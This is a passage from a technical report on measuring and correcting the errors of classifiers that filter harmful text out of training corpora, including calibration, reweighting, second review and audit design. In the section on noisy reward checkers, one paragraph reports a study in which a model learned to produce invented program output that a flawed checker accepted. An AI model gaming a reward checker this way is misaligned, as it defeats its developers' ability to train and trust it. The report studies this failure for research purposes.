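estimate = target share in sample + λ × (share flagged in corpus − share flagged in sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the filter, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. In the running example with 2,500 random documents, ordinary PPI has a standard error of 0.44 points, again worse than ignoring the filter. The best λ, about 0.15, lowers the standard error to 0.19 points, the same as the predictive-value estimator's. Chen and colleagues proved that the two estimators are equivalent in large samples with two classes.

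One value of λ may not be enough when there are more than two possible scores. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that gave ratings of 1, 2 or 3, where true quality didn't rise evenly with the rating. Estimating the average quality separately for each rating gave narrower intervals than PPI++. A developer whose filter scores documents from 0 to 5 could estimate the target share at each score in the same way.

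Recent work has applied these corrections mostly to language models that judge other models' answers. Chen and colleagues tested them on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. They looked at three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, each with 414 to 494 human votes, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 random splits, they used 10% of the human votes for correction and treated the rest as unknown.

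The judges were weak. Their sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than chance. In half of the six combinations of judge and pairing, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them nearly useless.

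The PPI++ result is less impressive beside the simplest alternative, which is to use only the human votes. Each correction used 41 to 49 human votes, which by themselves would give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide. In this test, the correction removed the judges' bias but didn't clearly add information beyond the human votes.

### When error rates differ between groups

With a random sample from the whole corpus, the predictive-value estimator gives the right overall prevalence even if the filter is more accurate on some kinds of text than on others. Comparing groups is harder because pooled error rates can distort the comparison. In the earlier example, 1.98% of forum pages and 0.89% of other pages were hazardous, and specificity was 90% on forum pages and 95% elsewhere. A developer who pooled all the labels would estimate specificity at 94.5%. If the developer used that figure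 for both groups, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a prevalence of 7.2% on forums and 0.3% elsewhere. Hazardous text would appear to be 24 times as common on forums as elsewhere, when the true ratio is 2.2 and the ratio of uncorrected flag rates is 2.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. The study compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro test. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's.

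| Estimated advantage of Gemma, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With shared error rates, the correction moved an already wrong estimate further from the true value, which the 95% intervals clearly excluded. With separate error rates, the intervals were no longer falsely precise, but they were too wide to be useful (from −64 to +53 points for Mistral Large). PPI++ gave the correct direction of the difference but overstated its size.

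Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model and checking whether the values differ. That check would have caught the biology problem, but it is not sufficient. In mathematics, the difference between the two models' values was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction showed a clear advantage for Qwen when the two models were practically tied.

Estimating the filter's misses separately for each group takes many more labels. If measuring them reasonably well in the whole corpus takes about 23,500 labels, each group with a similar rate of misses needs about the same number, so ten such groups need about 235,000. A developer may have to choose a few comparisons that matter most, such as one dialect against another, and use most of the labels for those.

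For regressions, a random validation sample can correct errors that vary between groups without a separate model of those errors. Kremers (2021), in *A general, simple, robust method to account for measurement error*, describes a method that fits the same regression three times: to the careful labels in the sample, to the machine labels in the sample, and to the machine labels in the full data. The corrected result is

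careful, sample + c × (machine, full data − machine, sample)

where c reflects how closely the careful and machine results move together. This has the same form as PPI++. Kremers simulated 1,000 datasets of 4,000 people, 400 of them with careful measurements, in which the error rates for the outcome depended on other variables. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true values 94.5% to 95.7% of the time. Intervals from the error-prone data alone did so at most 3.2% of the time.

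The alternative is to model the errors explicitly. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested four corrections on their simulated classifiers, and only their own maximum-likelihood method worked in every case, with the label as a cause or an outcome and with or without errors related to other variables. Such methods use the labels more efficiently if the developer has described the errors correctly. Kremers reports that, in earlier work by Tong and colleagues, the regression method above did somewhat worse than a likelihood method when the latter's assumptions held, but could do much better when they were wrong.

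### More than two classes

With several classes, the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes a matrix equation. Let M be the error matrix, in which each column gives the labels that documents of one true class receive. Then

observed shares = M × true shares, so true shares = M⁻¹ × observed shares

Suppose a corpus is 90% safe, 7% topical (discussing harm responsibly) and 3% toxic, and a filter labels documents as follows.

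| Label | Truly safe | Truly topical | Truly toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 96% | 20% | 10% |
| Topical | 3% | 70% | 30% |
| Toxic | 1% | 10% | 60% |

The filter would label 88.1% of documents safe, 8.5% topical and 3.4% toxic, and inverting the matrix recovers the true shares. But if the developer had estimated that the filter labels 2% of safe documents toxic, rather than the true 1%, the corrected toxic share would be 1.4%, less than half its true value.

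The number of error rates also grows quickly, because a filter with k classes has k(k − 1) of them. Three classes have 6, the six SafeLM scores have 30, and the 24 topics of Olmo 3 have 552. Lee and colleagues note that a developer may need to assume some structure in the matrix to get stable results, for instance that certain confusions never happen. With a random or stratified sample from the corpus itself, the developer can instead estimate the mix of true classes within each label and weight each estimate by the label's size. This predictive-value approach requires estimating just as many proportions, but it doesn't invert a matrix, so small errors don't grow in the same way.

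### When the careful labels are wrong

These corrections all assume the reference standard is correct. For rare content, even a very good reference standard can be too inaccurate. Suppose the careful labeller in the stratified example finds every target but mislabels 1% of harmless documents as targets. The labeller would then report about 22 targets instead of 2 among the 2,000 unflagged documents. The estimated prevalence would double to 2.0%, and the filter's sensitivity would appear to be 48% instead of 90.5%.

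Rechecking those 22 documents more carefully would remove most of the false alarms with little extra work. Because the recheck would cover only reported targets, it wouldn't find targets that the reference standard had missed. If the filter missed the same documents, the filter's estimated sensitivity would still be too high.

Model-made reference labels raise both concerns. Anthropic's synthetic test set had no human labels, and the audit of SafeLM relied on Claude's. Experts can check such labels by labelling a subset themselves. In *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier Predictions*, Tsymbalov (2025) set up such a test for a company whose classifier sorts customers' questions into about 250 types. Highly qualified annotators made 18,000 yes-or-no judgements of the classifier's predictions, and language models would replace the regular annotators only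 if the models did at least as well on every measure. Uncertain cases could still go to people. This test ensures that the model is no worse than the people it replaces, but a developer estimating a rare class also needs to know the model's false positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

Experts may also disagree because the question has no single right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish careless mistakes, real differences of interpretation, and the effect of making people choose one answer when they find two reasonable. They had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of online comments. When they selected a model by the usual comparison with human labels, it performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for more than one reasonable answer.

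When raters disagree, the prevalence can depend on how their ratings are combined. Suppose all raters would call 1% of documents toxic, 30% of raters would call another 5% toxic, and no raters would call the rest toxic. Prevalence is then 1% by majority vote and 2.5% if one randomly chosen rater labels each document. If a document counts as toxic when at least a fifth of raters would call it toxic, prevalence is 6%. Using a larger sample can't determine which figure is right. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cut-off as a policy decision and warn that any problem in the human ratings carries over to PPI.

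In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that epidemiologists can sometimes do without a perfect reference if they give two imperfect tests to everyone in two populations with different prevalences. The two tests have four possible pairs of results, so each population supplies three independent proportions. That makes six proportions in all, enough to estimate the six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. The method requires each test to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, and the tests' errors to be independent given the true class.

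Two text filters can easily break the independence assumption. Suppose both always flag the same 90% of target documents but treat the other 10% like harmless text, flagging them independently at a 5% false positive rate. Each filter's true sensitivity is then 90.5%. The Hui–Walter model would estimate it at 100% and each prevalence at 90% of its true value, because the flags don't distinguish the overlooked targets from harmless documents. The model would still fit the data perfectly. Adding a third or fourth filter that overlooks the same targets wouldn't help, so a developer would still need people to read some documents that no filter had flagged.

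### When there are too few careful labels

A developer with little or no validation data can at least use a probabilistic bias analysis to see how much the unknown error rates affect the estimate. The developer chooses plausible ranges for sensitivity and specificity, draws a random value from each, corrects the estimate with those values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the corrected estimates reflects uncertainty about the error rates, and the developer can add ordinary sampling error to it.

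Putri, Lundholm and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Cat exposure and asthma outcomes in a cohort of children with asthma and allergy*, a study of 30,277 Swedish children. They identified homes with cats from a national register that began only in 2023, so many owners had probably not registered their cats yet. They tried three ranges for the register's sensitivity (20% to 40%, 40% to 60%, and 50% to 70%) and one for its specificity (90% to 100%, with 95% most likely). They drew 1,000 sets of error rates for each scenario.

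Asthma attacks affected 3.3% of children with a registered cat and 3.5% of those without one, an odds ratio of about 0.94 before any adjustment. The corrected odds ratio had a median of 0.89 or 0.90 in all three scenarios, with limits of about 0.6 and 1.1. The researchers concluded that the direction of any association was uncertain. They assumed that error rates were the same for children with and without attacks. If parents of children with severe asthma were less likely to register a cat, the true odds ratio could lie outside these limits.

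The observed data can rule out part of a stated range. Only 9.4% of the children had a registered cat, so the register's specificity can't be below about 90.5%, because false positives alone would then exceed that share.

In the running example, suppose a developer has no validation sample but believes that sensitivity is between 80% and 95% and specificity between 94% and 96%. Drawing evenly from those ranges and discarding impossible combinations gives a median prevalence of 1.1%, with 95% of the results between about 0.06% and 2.2%. Nearly all of the spread comes from the two-percentage-point range for specificity. Using the 2,500 labels in the stratified example narrows the prevalence range to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%.

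## Can the mixture itself be repaired?

A validation subsample corrects totals, but it doesn't identify all the documents the filter got wrong. In the stratified example, 2,500 labels produced an estimate of about 940 missed targets, but the labellers had found only two of them. Deleting those two would hardly change the mixture, and deleting unflagged documents at random would remove about 940 harmless ones for every target.

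Any repair has to act on documents whose true class nobody has checked. A developer can move the filter's threshold, give some documents more weight, review some of them again, or change how the model learns from the labels.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Suppose a document has probability p of being a target. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false flag, and leaving it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when

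p > cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the principle of choosing the class with the lowest expected cost. In the two-class case, if one miss is as bad as 50 false flags, the developer should flag every document whose probability of belonging to the target class is above 1/51, or about 2%.

The rule also shows how much worse than a false flag a miss must be to justify a given filtering decision. If the scores in O'Brien and colleagues' filter were true probabilities, their threshold of 0.0105 would suit a developer who considered a miss 94 times as bad as a false flag. In the running example, 15.4% of flagged documents are targets, so removing them is worthwhile if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false flag. If a miss were more than 940 times as bad, even the unflagged documents would be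 too risky to keep, and the developer should discard the whole corpus.

That last result shows a weakness of the rule, which assumes that the harm from each error adds up. The hundredth document the filter misses on a subject may teach a model much less than the first. With harmless text, however, losing the last few documents of a kind is worse than losing the first few.

The rule also needs calibrated scores, meaning that 2% of the documents that score 2% are targets. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a data set in which half the documents are targets. In a corpus where only 1% are, the odds that a document with a given score is a target are 99 times lower. If a miss is as bad as 50 false flags, the developer should flag documents that score above 66%. At a score of 2%, only about one document in 5,000 would be a target. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out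 that calibration makes such adjustments possible when prevalence or the relative harm of errors changes. The adjustment assumes that each class looks the same in both collections, which the spectrum effect makes doubtful.

Summary measures of calibration can hide the problem. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) uses the expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. If the filter in the running example gave every flagged document a score of 50% and scored the rest correctly, this error would be only 2 percentage points, because flagged documents are just 5.85% of the corpus.

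A developer with a single threshold needs accurate scores only near that threshold. Labelling 2,000 documents from a narrow band of scores would estimate a target share of 2% with a standard error of 0.3 points. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes another option, which is to try many thresholds on labelled validation data and keep the one with the lowest total error, weighting each mistake by its severity. This avoids calibration, but a sample with only two missed targets provides little evidence about which threshold would catch targets like them.

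Thresholds can also differ between groups. A developer could calibrate the scores separately for each group and apply the same probability cut-off to all, but this wouldn't equalise false flags. When specificity was 90% on forum pages and 95% elsewhere, 15.4% of the flags on forum pages were correct, compared with 13.9% elsewhere, so the cost rule doesn't justify more leniency with forums, even though the filter removes their harmless pages at twice the rate.

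A developer who wants to protect those pages has to give more weight to the error of removing one wrongly. If a false flag on a forum page counted double, the 2% cut-off would rise to 3.8% for forums, and more of the hazardous forum pages would get through. To do the same for dialects, the developer would also need to know which dialect each document is written in, and dialect classifiers make many mistakes.

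### Reweighting what is left

If a filter has removed too much of one kind of harmless text, the developer can make the surviving documents of that kind count for more:

weight = target share / kept share

The target share is the share the developer wants that kind of text to have. In the differential example, responsible discussion of dangers fell from 5% of the harmless text to 3.15%, so its weight is 5/3.15, or 1.59. All other harmless text gets a weight of 95/96.85, or 0.98. The developer can multiply each document's training loss by its weight or change how often the document appears in training. Either way, 29,700 documents count as much as about 47,100 would without weighting.

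OpenAI used this method in 2022 for its image generator DALL·E 2, as *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains. The company had filtered violent and sexual images out of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It preferred removing too many images to removing too few, because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

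The filters also changed who appeared in the pictures. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. A model trained on the filtered data produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while one trained on unfiltered data produced some women. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in more sexualised contexts and that the classifiers were also biased.

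OpenAI trained another classifier to predict whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered data, which avoided choosing groups by hand. Each image's weight was the probability of "unfiltered" divided by the probability of "filtered", so an image with probabilities of 80% and 20% got a weight of 4. OpenAI deliberately made this classifier weak because a very strong one could learn the filter's exact rule and give every surviving image the same weight, leaving the bias uncorrected. With the weights, the changes in how often the two words appeared in captions shrank to about 1% in either direction. Caption words are only a proxy for what the images show, but the retrained model's pictures also moved closer to those of the unfiltered model.

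Reweighting can't restore a kind of text that the filter removed completely, because there are no documents left to weight. It also works badly when the remaining documents aren't typical of the original text. If the filter removed every lecture on laboratory safety but kept pages on suicide prevention, a weight of 1.59 would give the model more text about suicide prevention without restoring any of the laboratory safety lectures.

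Reweighting can also increase the weight of missed targets. If all 1,000 missed targets in the example resembled responsible discussion closely enough to get the same weight, the hazardous share of the mixture would rise from 0.11% to 0.17%, undoing part of the filtering.

Repeating text too many times can make a model worse at predicting new text. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) mixed web text with a limited amount of code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text, which they repeated up to seven times. Models predicted new mathematical text best after about five repetitions, and new text in the other domains after fewer. A weight of 1.59 is well below five, but if the filter had kept only 5% of the responsible discussion, the weight would be about 18.

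New text is still better than repeated text where it exists. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) tested nine ways of filling part of a training run with repeated text, and all were worse than using new text. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated documents supplied 10% of the training tokens, and the most harmful number of repeats wasted about a third of the computation at the largest scale tested. Repetition also encourages memorisation. OpenAI found that DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images that had many near-duplicates, and removed almost a quarter of the training data to stop this.

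Developers of language models now use similar weights to balance subjects. *Olmo 3* repeats web documents at different rates within each of its 24 topics, favouring those of higher quality, with a maximum of seven repeats. This is meant to improve general ability, not to repair a safety filter. For its next image generator, OpenAI changed the filter itself. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly to keep more images of women. Where the removed documents still exist, changing the filter is the better repair because it restores them instead of repeating documents already in the mixture.

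### Reviewing documents a second time

A more careful classifier, or a person, can review part of the corpus after the first filter has run. Suppose a second classifier has the same error rates as the filter in the running example and makes its errors independently. If it reviews the 58,500 flagged documents, it returns 47,025 of the 49,500 harmless ones to the mixture, along with 900 of the 9,000 targets. The review recovers about 52 harmless documents for each target it releases, so it is worthwhile if releasing one target does less harm than losing 52 harmless documents.

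It could also review unflagged documents that scored close to the threshold. In the earlier example, 41,500 such documents contained 800 of the 1,000 missed targets.

| Second review | Documents reviewed | Targets left in | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 49,500 |
| Flagged documents | 58,500 | 1,900 | 2,475 |
| Unflagged documents near the threshold | 41,500 | 280 | 51,535 |
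| Both | 100,000 | 1,180 | 4,510 |

Reviewing both groups leaves slightly more targets in the mixture than no review does, but it cuts the loss of harmless text by 91%. It means rechecking a tenth of the corpus. For a corpus the size of the one O'Brien and colleagues used, that would be 41 million documents, so a model would have to do nearly all of the reviewing.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the two classifiers make errors independently. If the second classifier always repeated half of the first one's false flags, the filter would still remove about 26,000 harmless documents after review, instead of 2,475.

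Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences related to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors overlapped so much that the nine together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, two models with that average overlap are worth about 1.4 votes.

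Buying the second model from another company may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models shared with one another. Combining different types of model worked better. On one test, adding five open-weight models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8.

Neither review in the table reaches the 200 missed targets that scored far below the threshold. OpenAI partly addressed this problem when it built the DALL·E 2 filters. It trained hundreds of versions of its classifier on different parts of the labelled data to find harmful images that the classifier tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label them.

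A developer working with text could start the same kind of search from the missed documents in a validation subsample. One missed lecture might lead to many others like it. But the search can only find documents that resemble a known miss, and two known misses provide few starting points.

### Correcting the training loss

A different approach keeps the wrong labels and changes the loss so that their effects cancel on average. Natarajan and colleagues proposed this for two-class labels in 2013. In the form that *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) gives, translated into the terms used here, a classifier that learns from a flagged document receives

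corrected loss = [specificity × loss if target − (1 − sensitivity) × loss if non-target] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an unflagged document, the two classes swap, as do the two error measures. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), Patrini and colleagues extended the method to any number of classes by multiplying the losses by the inverse of a matrix of error rates. Developers can use the method most directly to train a better filter from cheap, error-prone labels.

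The same algebra can be applied to the mixture. Ordinary removal gives unflagged documents a weight of 1 and flagged documents a weight of 0. To cancel the missed targets on average, the weights would have to be

unflagged: sensitivity / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

flagged: −(1 − sensitivity) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, the weights are 1.059 for unflagged documents and −0.118 for flagged ones. The negative weight means the model trains against flagged documents, as in Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method. The 1,000 missed targets contribute 1,000 × 1.059 and the 9,000 caught ones contribute 9,000 × −0.118, which add up to zero. The weights of the harmless documents add up to 990,000, as they would if the filter had made no mistakes.

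This works only if the caught targets teach the same things as the missed ones. Suppose again that the filter catches 98% of hazardous scientific papers and 82% of other hazardous documents, such as lectures. The total is still zero, but the papers have a combined weight of −471 and the other documents +471, so the model would train against the papers and still learn from the other documents.

Separate error rates for papers and lectures would fix this case. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes corrections that use different error rates for every item, but a validation subsample isn't enough to estimate those rates. Even a single pair of rates is hard to measure precisely enough. The stratified sample put the filter's sensitivity between 73% and 99%, so the weight of a flagged document could be anywhere from −0.40 to −0.01.

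### Noisy reward checkers

Recent work on language models applies these corrections to reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to a question, an automatic checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes accepted answers more likely. The checker is in effect a filter for correct answers, with its own sensitivity and specificity.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a classifier's errors are random, the direction of learning depends on its sensitivity + specificity − 1. The model improves if this value is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. The paper's experiments with programming tasks showed the same boundary.

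El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, adjusted the rewards for the checker's errors:

corrected reward = (reward + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to a single answer, using error rates estimated on 20% of the training questions, which were set aside for this. It raised one small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming tasks, the gains were between 0.1 and 1.5 points. The same pair of error rates was used for all questions and was estimated partly from wrong answers made by altering correct ones. Those may be easier or harder for a checker to reject than the model's own mistakes.

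Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a related correction on errors that depended on the question. Half of the reference answers were wrong answers that a model had produced. The correction gave no consistent improvement, even though the researchers supplied the true error rate.

They found the same with real mistakes in a data set for turning questions into database queries. People rechecked 600 examples and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate than models trained on the originals, and the loss correction didn't reliably close that gap. Relabelling a pretraining corpus, though, would be far harder than relabelling 600 examples.

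Reinforcement learning adds a danger that a fixed corpus doesn't have, because the model can learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, made a checker for arithmetic answers accept anything that contained the word "python". The model learned to write invented program output, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Random errors at rates of 20% or 50% mostly slowed learning. The checker's average error rate at the start of training didn't predict whether learning would slow or accuracy would collapse.

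Some methods avoid estimating error rates. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) learns only from the checker's high-confidence rejections. Other methods use a second review. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a system that sends only rejected answers to a small second model. The system improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step, but its developers didn't report how often the second model accepted wrong answers.

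### A worked audit

An audit has to measure both the harmful text the filter missed and the harmless text it removed. It should sample the corpus before removal, and the developer should keep the removed documents so that it can reverse mistakes. The table uses the version of the running example in which the filter removes too much responsible discussion of dangers.

| Figure to publish | Documents to label | Result | Standard error |
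|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | None | 5.7% | None |
| Precision | 500 flagged | 15.8% | 1.6 points |
| Missed targets per million documents | 1,000 unflagged near the threshold and 1,000 other unflagged | 1,000 | About 460 |
| Specificity for responsible discussion | 400 harmless documents of that kind | 60% | 2.4 points |
| Weight to restore its share | The same 400 | 1.59 | 0.06 |

These 2,900 labels would take one person about 48 hours at a minute each. The number of labels needed hardly depends on the size of the corpus, so the same sample size would be enough for a billion documents with similar error rates. The weight is much easier to estimate than the number of missed targets, because responsible discussion is five times as common as hazardous text and the filter misclassifies so much of it.

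A simple random sample would need about 8,000 documents to contain 400 examples of responsible discussion. A topic classifier can narrow the search, but the developer should also sample documents that the classifier rejects and weight the results. Otherwise, the audit would exclude any responsible discussion that the classifier wrongly rejects.

A second labeller should recheck every unflagged document that the first labeller reported as a target, along with a sample of the documents that the first labeller called harmless. By the 3/n rule of thumb, if 100 checks find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, which is too high for a class with a prevalence of 1%. With 1,000 error-free checks, the limit would be 0.3%.

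The developer should repeat the audit for each new crawl or major source, and whenever the filter, threshold or definition changes. Between audits, the developer can monitor the share flagged in each source without labeling more documents. In the original running example, this share would rise from 5.85% to 6.84% if specificity fell by one percentage point, and to 7.55% if prevalence rose to 3%. If the share changes, the developer should label a new sample to find out which of the two has happened. Opposite changes can cancel out, so a small random sample from every new batch is worth labeling even when the share is steady.

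Reward checkers need to be tested more often, because the model's answers change as it learns. One method in Gupta and Joshi's survey sends about 10% of rejected answers to a second checker throughout training to keep its estimate of wrongful rejections current. Gupta and Joshi recommend publishing a checker's error rates at both the start and the end of training, measured on the model's own answers.

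Alongside the figures in the table, a developer should publish the filter's version and threshold, its written definition of the target class, how the sample was drawn, and who or what supplied the reference labels. The developer should also report the share of each important kind of text before and after filtering, and any weights used to restore it. If an audit leads the developer to change the mixture, the published figures should come from a new sample of the repaired mixture, since the old estimates are based on documents that may no longer be in it.
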